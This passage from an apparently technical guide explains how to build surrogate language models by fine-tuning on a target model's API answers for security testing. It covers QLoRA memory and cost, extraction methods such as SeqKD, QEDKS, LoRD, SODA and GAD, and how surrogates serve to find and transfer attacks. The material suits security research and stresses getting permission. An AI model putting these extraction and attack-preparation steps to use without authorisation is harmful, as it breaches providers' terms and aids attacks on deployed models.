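If the last weight were 2.00 instead of 0.16, the scaling constant would be 2.00, and the other seven weights would shrink to between −0.10 and 0.055. Three of them (0.02, −0.05 and 0.07) would round to zero, and −0.20 and −0.13 would both come back as −0.18. The method uses small blocks so that an unusually large weight reduces the precision of only the other 63 weights in its block.

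### Scaling constants, paging and conversion

Small blocks need many scaling constants. One 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds 0.5 bits per weight, an eighth of the space the 4-bit weights take. Dettmers and colleagues therefore quantise the constants too, which they call double quantisation. The method takes 256 constants at a time, subtracts their mean, and stores each in 8 bits, with one 32-bit constant for the group. This cuts the overhead from 0.5 bits per weight to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256), or about 0.127 bits, bringing the total to 4.127 bits per weight. On a 65-billion-parameter model, it saves about 3 GB.

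Paged optimisers handle peaks in memory use. When a batch with long examples fills the GPU, the software moves Adam's running averages to main memory and brings them back for the next update. Dettmers and colleagues needed paging to train a 33-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB GPU and a 65-billion-parameter model on a 48 GB GPU. They saw no slowdown on the larger model at a batch size of 16, but did not work out when paging would slow training. *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025) found that paged optimisers raised the training speed of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an 8 GB consumer GPU by up to 25%, from 500 to 628 tokens a second.

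QLoRA saves space only in storage, because the multiplications still use 16-bit numbers. Each time the model needs a matrix, the software restores it to 16 bits and multiplies. With Ŵ for the restored matrix, the calculation is

y = Ŵx + (α/r)BAx

where B and A are an ordinary LoRA adapter in 16 bits. The same conversion happens again in the backward pass, which carries the error signal through Ŵ to the adapters in earlier layers.

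The adapter trains alongside the rounded weights, so it can learn to offset some of the rounding error. An analyst who later attaches it to the original 16-bit base gets a slightly different model from the one that training produced, and should repeat any measurements made on the quantised version.

### Estimated memory for two sizes of model

The table shows estimated training memory, excluding activations, for base models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The estimates assume that QLoRA quantises every base weight and that both methods use a rank-16 adapter on all attention and feed-forward matrices. Such an adapter has about 42 million weights for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and about 207 million for one with 70 billion.

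| Method | Memory per base weight | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with Adam | 16 bytes | 128 GB | 1,120 GB |
| LoRA | 2 bytes | 16 GB + 0.7 GB for the adapter | 140 GB + 3.3 GB |
| QLoRA | 4.13 bits | 4.1 GB + 0.7 GB | 36.1 GB + 3.3 GB |

The 70-billion-parameter model needs at least fourteen 80 GB GPUs for full fine-tuning, two for LoRA and one for QLoRA. For an analyst without a cluster, QLoRA's main advantage is that it allows a larger surrogate.

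Published estimates vary depending on what they include. *LoRAFusion* counts 32 bytes per adapter weight, which would double the adapter figures in the table. Dettmers and colleagues put full fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model at more than 780 GB, and their slides on QLoRA give 84 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model and 840 GB for a 70-billion-parameter one. These figures come to 12 bytes per weight, the total without the 32-bit copy. For QLoRA, the slides give 5 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model and 46 GB for the 70-billion-parameter one.

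### Measured memory

Measured memory peaks are higher than the estimates because the measurements include activations. *AQLoRA* (Islam, 2026) compared LoRA and QLoRA on the same GPU with rank-8 adapters. *Nonlinearity as Rank* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on programming tasks with LoRA, and *BQ-LoRA* (2026) used QLoRA with longer examples than *AQLoRA* did.

| Source | Base model | Method | Peak memory |
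|---|---|---|---|
| Islam | Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA, rank 8 | 20.5 GB |
| Islam | Qwen2.5-7B | QLoRA, rank 8 | 10.8 GB |
| Islam | Qwen2.5-14B | QLoRA, rank 8 | 13.3 GB |
| *BQ-LoRA* | Qwen2.5-7B | QLoRA, rank 16 | 14.3 GB |
| *Nonlinearity as Rank* | Llama-3-8B | LoRA, rank 8 | 31.7 GB |
| *Nonlinearity as Rank* | Llama-3-8B | LoRA, rank 32 | 32.1 GB |

Islam's LoRA and QLoRA results for Qwen2.5-7B show a memory saving of 9.7 GB, which matches the theory. The model has about 7.6 billion weights, but QLoRA software normally leaves the input embeddings and the output layer in 16 bits, so it quantises only about 6.5 billion. Cutting those from 16 bits to 4.13 should save 9.7 GB. Everything other than the base weights took about 5.2 GB with either method. Because the embeddings and output layer stay in 16 bits, a model with a large vocabulary saves less than the table of estimates implies. Llama-3.1-8B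 has about a billion weights in those layers, so its quantised base takes closer to 5.7 GB than 4.1 GB.

Rank hardly affects total memory use. In *Nonlinearity as Rank*, raising the rank from 8 to 32 added about 0.4 GB to a peak of nearly 32 GB. The length of the training examples has a much larger effect. *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026) trained LoRA variants on a 16-bit Qwen2.5-7B on a 20 GB GPU, using two 384-token examples at a time, but every configuration ran out of memory at 2,048 tokens.

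An analyst short of memory should therefore shorten the examples or process fewer at once before lowering the rank. Gradient checkpointing can also save memory by discarding most activations and recalculating them during the backward pass, though this makes each training step slower. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model processing one example at a time, Dettmers and colleagues found that checkpointing reduced one large component of this memory from 567 MB to 18 MB.

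### Why less memory does not mean less time

Although LoRA trains few weights, it does about two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab derives this figure by counting multiplications for a matrix with N rows and N columns. The forward pass takes N² multiplications per token. The backward pass takes N² to carry the error signal to the previous layer and another N² to calculate the gradient of the matrix itself.

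LoRA avoids only the last of these steps. It still needs the forward pass and has to carry the error signal back through every frozen matrix between the answer and the earliest adapter. The adapter adds 6Nr multiplications, so the total is 2N² + 6Nr instead of 3N². For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, this total is 67% of 3N² at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. The count leaves out the attention calculation, which neither method reduces and which grows with the length of the text.

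LoRA can train more slowly than full fine-tuning even though it requires less arithmetic. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed forward and backward passes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, for three models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. LoRA took between 11% and 47% longer than full fine-tuning in all six comparisons. Ko attributes this to the GPU processing the adapter's small multiplications one after another, which leaves much of the chip idle. These timings exclude the optimiser's update, which requires far less computation with LoRA, and the slowdown should shrink as the base matrices get larger.

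QLoRA also has to convert weights from 4 bits to 16, which takes time. Islam found that 16-bit LoRA ran 16.6 to 41.8% faster than QLoRA on five models (21.9% on Qwen2.5-7B). This is compatible with Dettmers and colleagues' report of no loss of speed, because they compared QLoRA with full fine-tuning. The slowdown can be larger on a tiny model. In *How Small Can You Go?* (2026), full fine-tuning of a 60-million-parameter model took 230 seconds, LoRA at rank 8 took 195 and QLoRA took 442.

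When memory is the bottleneck, though, using less of it also saves time. *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) used a GPU with only 8 GB of memory. LoRA took 59 minutes at rank 16 and 73 minutes at rank 256, while full fine-tuning took 384 minutes. The lower-rank runs could process eight examples at a time without checkpointing. At rank 896, the researchers had to reduce this to two and turn checkpointing on, and LoRA took almost as long as full fine-tuning.

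The conversion also slows the finished surrogate when it writes answers. In *Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference*, Qi, Jiang and Annavaram (2026) measured this on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Conversion took 39.8% of the running time when the model answered two prompts at once and 21.4% when it answered 64. The share is smaller for large batches because the software converts each matrix once for all the prompts in a batch. Qi and colleagues also wrote a faster conversion routine that made a 70-billion-parameter model up to 1.54 times as fast without changing its output. In reinforcement learning, where a model writes many answers during training, *QeRL* (2025) reports that QLoRA ran at 0.7 to 0.8 times LoRA's speed, and attributes this to slow generation.

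An analyst with enough memory can avoid this overhead by restoring the base weights to 16 bits once, after training, and keeping them there. The restored weights have the same rounding errors, so the surrogate is essentially the same model but takes up more memory.

### What 4-bit storage costs in accuracy

Dettmers and colleagues found that using an NF4 base caused almost no loss of accuracy after fine-tuning. They trained adapters on four sizes of LLaMA with two datasets and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Average accuracy was 53.0% with a 16-bit base, 53.1% with NF4 and 52.2% with an ordinary 4-bit floating-point format, so the choice of quantisation levels had a small effect.

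More recent measurements mostly agree. Islam tested models on eight sets of common-sense and science questions after training on similar material.

| Base model | LoRA on a 16-bit base | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 (1.4 billion parameters) | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.0% | 88.8% |

Islam repeated some of these experiments with the same random seed, and the scores varied about as much as they did with different seeds. Most of the gaps in the table are too small to distinguish from that noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026) likewise reports no statistically detectable difference between NF4 and 16-bit weights on five benchmarks, using a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning.

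The losses can be larger when no fine-tuning follows the rounding. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, compares a widely used 4-bit format (not NF4) with 16-bit weights. The model with 32 billion parameters lost nothing, the one with 7 billion lost 2.1 percentage points, the one with 3.7 billion lost 6.9, and the one with 0.9 billion lost 5.3. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises a much larger study by Kurtic and colleagues, with over 500,000 evaluations of Llama-3.1 models from 8 to 405 billion parameters. There, 4-bit integer weights often did about as well as 8-bit formats, one of which lost 1 to 3%.

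Model size explains some of the difference, and fine-tuning probably explains some of the rest, since an adapter can compensate for rounding and a model that is only quantised has no adapter. The 60-million-parameter model in *How Small Can You Go?* fits this explanation. When translating questions into database queries, it exactly matched the reference query 53.4% of the time with LoRA and 53.2% with QLoRA. Full fine-tuning reached 71.2%, so restricting the change to a low rank lowered this model's accuracy far more than quantising the base did.

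For a fixed amount of memory, a larger quantised model usually beats a smaller 16-bit one. In Islam's experiments, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with QLoRA scored 91.1% and peaked at 13.3 GB, while the 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit LoRA scored 89.0% and needed 20.5 GB. If an analyst worries that a small surrogate lacks abilities the target has, quantising a larger base model is therefore worth considering before settling for a smaller one.

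These figures are all averages, and rounding can improve some answers and worsen others without changing the average. The benchmarks also don't test whether quantisation changes a model's safety behaviour.

### What a whole study costs

Fine-tuning is only one expense. The analyst also pays for the target's answers, for the GPU time in which the surrogate generates text and undergoes security tests, and for confirming the findings on the target. The total is

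C = (n + m)q + h(kT + S) + L

where

- n is the number of target answers used for training, and m the number used to confirm findings
- q is the price of one query to the target
- h is the hourly price of a GPU
- k is the number of training runs, and T the hours each run takes
- S is the number of GPU hours spent generating and testing with the surrogate
- L is the cost of people's time.

LoRA and QLoRA affect the terms with h. They don't reduce the number of answers the analyst has to buy or the price of each.

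GPU and API prices change often and differ between providers, so this example assumes round prices, which an analyst should replace with current ones. A GPU costs $2 an hour, and the target costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A 200-token prompt with a 500-token answer then costs $0.0081.

The analyst buys 1,000 answers and trains Qwen2.5-7B on them with QLoRA for three passes. *BQ-LoRA* measured 1.079 seconds per step on an A100 with four 1,024-token examples per step, so the three passes' 750 steps take about 13.5 minutes. That run adapted only the attention matrices, and adapting the feed-forward matrices too would take somewhat longer. The analyst makes 20 runs to compare ranks, learning rates and random seeds. The best surrogate then generates 50,000 answers to test prompts, at an assumed 1,000 tokens a second, and the analyst sends the 500 most interesting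 prompts to the target.

| Expense | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Target answers for training | 1,000 | $8.10 |
| Training | 20 runs, 4.5 hours in total | $8.99 |
| Surrogate answers | 50,000, in 6.9 hours | $13.89 |
| Target answers for confirmation | 500 | $4.05 |
| Total without labour | | $35.03 |

A single training run costs 45 cents. If 16-bit LoRA were 22% faster, as in Islam's test, it would save about 8 cents. The difference in speed hardly matters at this scale, so the analyst should choose whichever method fits on the available GPU.

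The balance changes with the size of the study. With 100,000 answers instead of 1,000, the data would cost $810 and each training run about $45. If the provider also bills for hidden reasoning, each answer costs more but gives the analyst no more text to train on. Gradient-guided searches can run the surrogate hundreds or thousands of times per prompt, so S may be much larger than in the example.

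Labour will often be the largest cost. A person who spends one minute on each of the 500 confirmed answers will work for more than eight hours, and at almost any professional wage that costs more than everything in the table combined.

Sending all 50,000 test prompts to the target would have cost $405 at the same prices, compared with $13.89 for running them on the surrogate. This saving is useful only if the surrogate's failures predict the target's.

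## Training the surrogate on the target's answers

To build a surrogate, an analyst chooses a base model and a list of prompts, collects the target's answers, cleans them, trains the adapter and decides when to stop. Extraction methods change different parts of this process. Liu and colleagues compared six of them:

| Method | Prompts | What the surrogate trains on |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD (sequence-level knowledge distillation) | A fixed list | The target's full answers |
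| Model Leeching | A fixed list, put into templates | The part of each answer that solves the task |
| QEDKS (query-efficient domain knowledge stealing) | Questions built from the target's earlier answers | The target's full answers |
| LoRD (locality reinforced distillation) | A fixed list | The target's answers and pairs of the surrogate's own |
| SODA (semi on-policy distillation with alignment) | A fixed list | Each target answer paired with one of the surrogate's own |
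| GAD (generative adversarial distillation) | A fixed list | Scores from a second model that learns to tell target from surrogate |

### Choosing the base model

A surrogate gets most of its behaviour from its base model, because training on a thousand answers can have only a limited effect. Liu and colleagues gave 508 multiple-choice questions to a target, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, and to several models with about 7 billion. They counted how often each smaller model chose the same option as the target.

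| Smaller model | Same option as the target |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained only | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after SeqKD on 1,000 answers | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after QEDKS with 1,000 queries | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no extraction | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no extraction | 70.5% |

The experiment tested a method for recognising copies, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an example of a model that was not a copy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nevertheless agreed with the target far more often than any of the copies did, though some of that agreement only reflects both models answering correctly. Even so, an analyst whose target follows instructions should start from an instruction-tuned base. Otherwise, much of the query budget will go towards training the surrogate to follow instructions.

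When the target is a closed commercial model, the best open base may lack some of its abilities, and the difference can be hard to see in ordinary conversation. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored answers to everyday chat prompts. GPT-5-Chat, the target, scored 51.7. Before any training on its answers, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 50.0 and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct 45.8. These scores measure the quality of the answers rather than their resemblance to the target's, and everyday prompts probably don't need the abilities that separate the models. An analyst should compare candidate bases with the target on the kind of task the security test will use, and repeat the comparison whenever the target changes.

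### Choosing the prompts

Zhao and colleagues distinguish general extraction, which uses a broad set of prompts, from targeted extraction, which uses prompts aimed at a particular ability or type of response. Liu and colleagues used a broad set of 100,000 prompts. About 80% were instructions that real users had typed to chatbots, and the rest came from eleven public question sets.

A small sample from a broad pool contains few prompts on most topics. School mathematics problems from one of those question sets make up 2% of the pool, so a sample of 1,000 prompts includes about 20 of them. If the behaviour under test is just as rare in ordinary use, the surrogate will be trained on about 20 examples of it. Targeted prompts provide many more, but the surrogate may then differ little from its base model outside the targeted area, and tests there would mostly measure the base model. An analyst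 who knows what the security test will cover can choose most of the prompts from that area and use general prompts for the rest.

Training prompts must also stay separate from test prompts. Liu and colleagues removed every pool prompt that exactly matched a test question, ignoring differences in case and spacing. This doesn't catch reworded questions. The pool also contained training questions from five of the six question sets they used to measure accuracy, so most of their accuracy figures come from kinds of question the surrogate may have been trained on.

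*Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes QEDKS, a method for an analyst who doesn't know the target's speciality and so can't write targeted prompts. The analyst starts with a few open-ended prompts that contain no specialist terms. Software picks out the technical terms in the target's answers and creates questions about each term's definition, category, function and place in a larger whole. When an answer covers several topics, the software adds a follow-up question about each one.

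To choose the next question for the target, the software has the surrogate answer the waiting questions and sends the one whose answer has the highest perplexity, which it treats as a sign of uncertainty. At regular intervals, the software also groups recent answers by topic and sends a question about the least-covered topic. If the two models' answers to a question differ widely, the software prompts the target to explain the surrogate's mistake and adds the explanation to the training data.

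Li, Yuan and colleagues report better results with fewer queries in medicine and finance. They acknowledge that perplexity is only a rough guide to what the surrogate doesn't know, since a question with many acceptable wordings can also have high perplexity. The corrections are a bigger problem for security work, because they are based on the assumption that the surrogate was wrong and elicit explanations that the target wouldn't give an ordinary user. They may teach the surrogate medical facts without making it behave more like the target. Liu and colleagues turned off perplexity-based selection in their version, so their results test the generated questions but not the method of choosing among them.

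### Collecting and cleaning the answers

The sampling temperature controls how random the target's choice of tokens is. At temperature 0, which Liu and colleagues used, the target always picks its most probable token. This makes the data easier to reproduce but hides the variety that users see. Analysts who plan to test the target at its normal settings should collect answers at those settings too. They should also record the model version, the date and any fixed instructions sent with the prompts. A provider may update a model during collection without changing its name, and the surrogate would then be trained on answers from two different models.

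When cleaning the data, a security analyst needs to keep the target's wrong answers, which a developer who wants a capable model would delete, because the target's mistakes are part of the behaviour under study. Refusals belong in the data for the same reason. The analyst can remove failed requests and accidental duplicates. Answers that hit the length limit need care, because training software normally adds an end-of-answer token to each example, and a surrogate trained on truncated answers may learn to stop mid-sentence.

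Model Leeching cleans the target's responses much more heavily. It extracts the part of each response that answers the question and trains the surrogate only on that. In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023) used the method to copy a particular ability of ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, and they report 73% exact-match similarity between the copy and the target. The survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) divides the method into four stages, the last of which uses the copy to look for weaknesses. Training on extracted answers suits tasks with short factual answers. Extraction removes the target's hedges, warnings and style, so it doesn't suit tests of how the target declines a request or explains a risk. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, Model Leeching produced accurate surrogates, but their answers resembled the target's least.

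### The training loss

SeqKD trains the surrogate to give high probability to the target's answers. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced it for translation models. For a prompt x and a target answer with tokens y₁, …, y_N, the loss is

L = −[log q(y₁ | x) + log q(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log q(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_{N−1})]

where q is the probability the surrogate gives to each token after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the target's answer. The surrogate reads the prompt, but the prompt's tokens don't count towards the loss.

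Suppose the prompt asks whether a piece of code checks its input, and the target answers "No." This answer has three tokens: the word, the full stop and the end-of-answer token.

| Token | Surrogate's probability | −log q |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| . | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| End of answer | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Whole answer | 0.36 | 1.022 |

The surrogate gives the whole answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and −log 0.36 is 1.022, the same as the sum of the three losses. If a training step raises the probability of "No" to 0.8 and does not change the other two, the loss falls to 0.552.

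Because the loss adds up over tokens, a 500-token answer contributes far more terms than a short one. Short answers often contain a decision, such as whether code is safe or whether to help with a request. If the analyst wants to study those decisions, it makes sense to weight each answer equally or include more prompts that get short answers.

### What token probabilities would add

The text shows which token the target chose but not how close the alternatives came. Suppose that for the first token, the target gave "No" a probability of 0.6, "Yes" 0.3 and "It" 0.1, while the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. An analyst who could see the target's probabilities p could train the surrogate to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

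D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)]

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens v. Here it is 0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.1) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.30. It reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Most of the 0.30 comes from "Yes", which the surrogate underestimates. The text-only loss depends just on the probability of "No", so it gives no sign that "Yes" was a serious alternative.

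An analyst can recover the same information from text by repeating each prompt enough times. D(p‖q) equals −Σ p(v) log q(v) minus a quantity that depends only on the target. If the target samples its answers from p, the SeqKD loss estimates the first term, so with unlimited samples both methods train towards the same surrogate. Estimating the 0.6 probability of "No" to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 370 requests for a single prompt. At temperature 0, repeating the prompt doesn't help, because the target returns "No" every time and training pushes the surrogate's probability for "No" towards 1. The surrogate can then assign a probability near 1 to one answer on prompts where the target was close to giving another, and these may be the prompts on which a small change makes the target fail.

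Kim and Rush found that their translation model's top output had on average only 1.3% of the total probability for German and English, and 2.3% for Thai and English. Training on these single outputs still worked better than matching word probabilities for German and English, and about equally well for Thai and English. Losing the probabilities therefore need not greatly reduce a surrogate's capability, but it is a bigger problem for an analyst who wants to know how close the target came to a different answer.

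Training on text allows the surrogate to come from any model family, because the surrogate's own tokenizer can split the target's answers into tokens. Matching probabilities is difficult when the two models split text into different tokens, as Chi and colleagues point out.

### Errors the surrogate never practises on

During SeqKD training, the surrogate predicts each token from the target's answer up to that point. When it generates its own answers, it has to continue from what it has already written, including any errors. Because the training data doesn't include text with these errors, one wrong token makes another more likely. Researchers call this problem exposure bias.

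In a long answer, a surrogate will almost unavoidably write something the target would not. If it had a 1% chance of doing so at each token, about 99.3% of its 500-token answers would contain at least one such departure. Many departures would be harmless, but the unusual prompts used in security tests are likely to cause more of them, and earlier in the answer.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, addressed this by having the student write the answers and using the teacher's probabilities to grade every token. The student thus learns what the teacher would do after the student's own mistakes. Averaged over students of different sizes, the method's gains were 2.1 times those of standard distillation on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) notes that the developers of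 the open models Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 have adopted this kind of training. An analyst who sees only the target's text can't copy it directly, because it requires the probabilities the target gives to the surrogate's tokens.

### Training on the surrogate's own attempts

SODA, LoRD and GAD replace those missing probabilities with comparisons between the target's answers and the surrogate's.

SODA is the simplest. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, have the untrained base model answer every prompt once. They then train briefly with SeqKD and continue with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The target's answer is always the preferred one. For each pair the loss is

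−log σ(β[log q(y_T)/q₀(y_T) − log q(y_S)/q₀(y_S)])

where y_T is the target's answer, y_S is the base model's, q₀ is the surrogate's probability at the start of this stage, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start q equals q₀ and the loss is 0.693. If training raises log q(y_T) by 5 and lowers log q(y_S) by 5, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.313.

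Chen and colleagues justify the pairs by arguing that a small model's answers are almost always worse than a leading model's. Quality matters less to a security analyst, who needs the two answers to differ in ways typical of the two models. When both models give essentially the same answer in different words, SODA still teaches the surrogate to avoid its own version. Dropping such pairs would be sensible but would need testing. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the base model's answers become less informative as the surrogate moves away from the base. Liu and colleagues tested a variant that took the surrogate's answers after SeqKD training instead of before.

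LoRD collects new attempts as training proceeds. In the version that Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, the surrogate writes two answers to each prompt. After further training, the software checks which of the two has gained more probability. It treats that one as closer to the target's answer and calls it y⁺, and calls the other y⁻. The loss, before a final rescaling, is

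log q(y⁻) − log q(y⁺) + clip[log q(y⁻) − log q(y_T)]

The first two terms favour the better attempt over the worse one. The last term favours the target's answer over the worse attempt, and clipping limits its size. Without this term, the surrogate would soon learn only from its own preferences. If neither attempt looks good enough, the target's answer replaces the better attempt, y⁺.

Liang and colleagues argue that this exploration greatly reduces the number of answers an analyst needs. Their calculation compares LoRD with a SeqKD run that collects every possible answer to every prompt. Nobody does this, so the calculation is little evidence of the savings at a budget of 1,000. They also show that with unlimited data, the methods lead to the same surrogate.

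GAD trains a second model, the discriminator, to score the target's answers above the surrogate's. The discriminator starts as a copy of the surrogate with an extra output for the score. The surrogate learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that score well, while the discriminator keeps adapting to the surrogate's latest answers. Chi and colleagues found this adaptation essential, because when they froze the discriminator, the surrogate learned within about 300 steps to get high scores with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the target's.

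In tests, GAD surrogates got better quality scores than SeqKD surrogates, even though SeqKD's answers shared more short word sequences with the target's. But in a toy experiment, SeqKD spread its probability over everything the target did, while GAD concentrated on the parts it could imitate well. If the same happens in language models, GAD may leave out rare behaviour, and a target's failures are often rare.

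GAD also takes a lot of compute because it trains two models and generates several new answers per prompt at every step. Chen and colleagues report that SODA trains ten times as fast as GAD and uses 27% less GPU memory. Chi and colleagues trained on 200,000 target answers, but with only 1,000, Liu and colleagues found that neither GAD nor LoRD beat SeqKD on average accuracy. An analyst with few target answers can therefore start with SeqKD and then try SODA, which needs no further answers from the target.

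Newer methods use other forms of feedback. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) mentions one in which the target scores the surrogate's answers in words, and another that generates a separate marking scheme for each prompt. The first uses up the query budget throughout training. The paper itself proposes stabilizing GAD's discriminator by making persistent comparisons part of its training.

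### Deciding when to stop

Liu and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters with α set to 32 and kept the final checkpoint of each. Their SeqKD run made one pass over the 1,000 answers in batches of 32, or about 31 updates. QEDKS made two passes in batches of 16, or about 125 updates, at ten times the learning rate. This more intensive training may partly explain why QEDKS brought Qwen2.5-7B closer to the target on the multiple-choice questions while SeqKD hardly moved it. Both runs used the same models and query budget, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the training settings.

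Chi and colleagues saved a version every 50 steps and chose the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length, a rule that selects for quality. To select for resemblance to the target, a security analyst could set aside some of the target's answers and stop training when the loss on them no longer falls. This loss also shows when the surrogate has begun to memorise its training answers. It doesn't capture exposure bias, which affects only text the surrogate writes itself, so the analyst should also have the surrogate answer the held-out prompts and compare the results with the target's answers.

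### What providers withhold and forbid

Liang and colleagues note that commercial APIs typically don't expose the target's full token probabilities. Many also hide the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, or return only a summary. A surrogate trained on the final answers has to answer without that intermediate reasoning. It may match the target on easy questions but do worse on questions where the target's answer depended mostly on hidden reasoning. An attack or test that acts on the reasoning may have nothing comparable to act on in the surrogate.

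Rate limits affect both the size of the study and the choice of method. At 60 requests a minute, 1,000 answers take about 17 minutes and 100,000 take about 28 hours. SeqKD, LoRD, SODA and GAD can reuse one stored set of answers, so an analyst can try each without contacting the target again. QEDKS has to keep sending the target new questions.

Terms of service can rule out the project, because commercial providers commonly forbid customers to use a model's answers to train competing models. Whether a surrogate kept for private testing counts as competing depends on the wording. Zhao and colleagues describe continuing allegations, some of them contested, that AI developers have built products by copying commercial models through their APIs. A security analyst's queries may look just like such copying to the provider.

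An analyst should get written permission before collecting any answers. The permission should cover training a model on them, the number of queries, who may use the surrogate, and whether the analyst must delete it afterwards. Permission to test the target for weaknesses doesn't necessarily include permission to copy it. Liu and colleagues add that the prompts may have their own data licences. An analyst who is still developing a method can practise on an open-weight target, as Liu and colleagues did, and can then also check the surrogate against the target's weights.

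## What can be copied without knowing how the target was fine-tuned

An analyst can imitate a target without knowing how its developer fine-tuned it. SeqKD and the other extraction methods use prompts and the target's answers, and don't require the developer's data or settings, or knowledge of whether the developer used LoRA or full fine-tuning. The surrogate approximates the target's behaviour on the prompts the analyst sent and on similar ones. It doesn't reveal the target's base model, training data or fine-tuning method, because many combinations of these lead to the same answers.

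### Different weights, same answers

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. The first input is active when a prompt asks about medicine, and the second when the prompt is polite. All of the analyst's medical prompts are polite and none of the others are, so the two inputs are always equal. The table shows three changes the developer might have made to the layer's matrix, with semicolons separating the rows of each change.

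| Change | Rank | Added to the output for input (2, 2) | Added to the output for input (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1 0; 0 0] | 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| [0 1; 0 0] | 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| [1 0; 1 −1] | 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |

The analyst can't distinguish these changes with their prompts, even though one has a higher rank than the others. Adding a single rude medical question could reveal a difference. In general, two changes D₁ and D₂ have the same effect on an input x whenever (D₁ − D₂)x = 0. Which of the possible changes a surrogate learns depends on its own rank, learning rate and starting values.

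Real training sets are more varied than this. A thousand answers of 500 tokens send 500,000 inputs through each layer, far more than the 4,096 dimensions of a typical input. An analyst who could see a layer's inputs and outputs could often solve for the change fine-tuning made to it, but text-only access shows neither. Written answers also omit the model's token probabilities, and a change in one layer can offset a change in another.

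Even an analyst who knew the exact change to a matrix couldn't work out the adapter behind it. For any invertible r-by-r matrix M,

BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A)

so B and A can take endlessly many values without affecting the model. In the rank-1 example used earlier to explain LoRA, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the product the same. A rank-32 adapter can also make a rank-16 change by leaving half its directions unused, and full fine-tuning can make the same change with no adapter at all.

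### Copying with and without the same base

Knowing the base model helps an analyst more than knowing any other part of the recipe, because an adapter on a different base also has to make up for the difference in pretraining.

*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of building the surrogate on a different base from the target's. It tested only image classifiers, so its figures don't show how well the method would copy a language model. Each target was a vision transformer with a rank-4 LoRA adapter for one recognition task. The surrogates, also with rank-4 adapters, started either from the target's base or from a model of the same architecture with different pretraining. They learned from the target's responses to synthetic images, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the accuracy of the version that used its queries on images that were difficult for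 the surrogate.

| Task | Target | Surrogate, same base | Surrogate, different base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.1% | 73.2% | 50.1% |
| Everyday objects | 94.5% | 89.3% | 65.0% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.5% | 82.6% | 65.1% |
| Food | 91.1% | 80.6% | 44.5% |
| Flowers | 98.7% | 87.5% | 61.2% |

Using a different base model from the target's lowered the surrogate's score by 18 to 36 percentage points. On indoor scenes, the surrogate with the same base as the target reached 96.60% of the target's accuracy. The paper's abstract presents this figure as if it also applied to different bases, but the best result with a different base was 76.09%. Both figures measure accuracy, not how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

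The experiment used only one alternative base, and that model may have been less suited to these tasks. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a weaker base rather than a mismatched one.

These targets returned a probability for every class. When they returned only a label, the score of a simpler version of the method fell from 75.35% to 67.00% on birds with the same base, but rose from 51.75% to 56.69% on everyday objects with the different base. Wang and colleagues suggest that labels may have kept the surrogate from fitting the synthetic images too closely.

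Wang and colleagues also tested whether a surrogate that closely matches the target on its speciality matches it on other inputs. They trained a surrogate with a different base model on the target's own training images, which an outsider would not normally have. The two models' predictions differed more on general web images than on new images of the kind the target was built for. The researchers attribute this to the difference in pretraining, but they didn't run the same test on a same-base surrogate, which might have diverged too.

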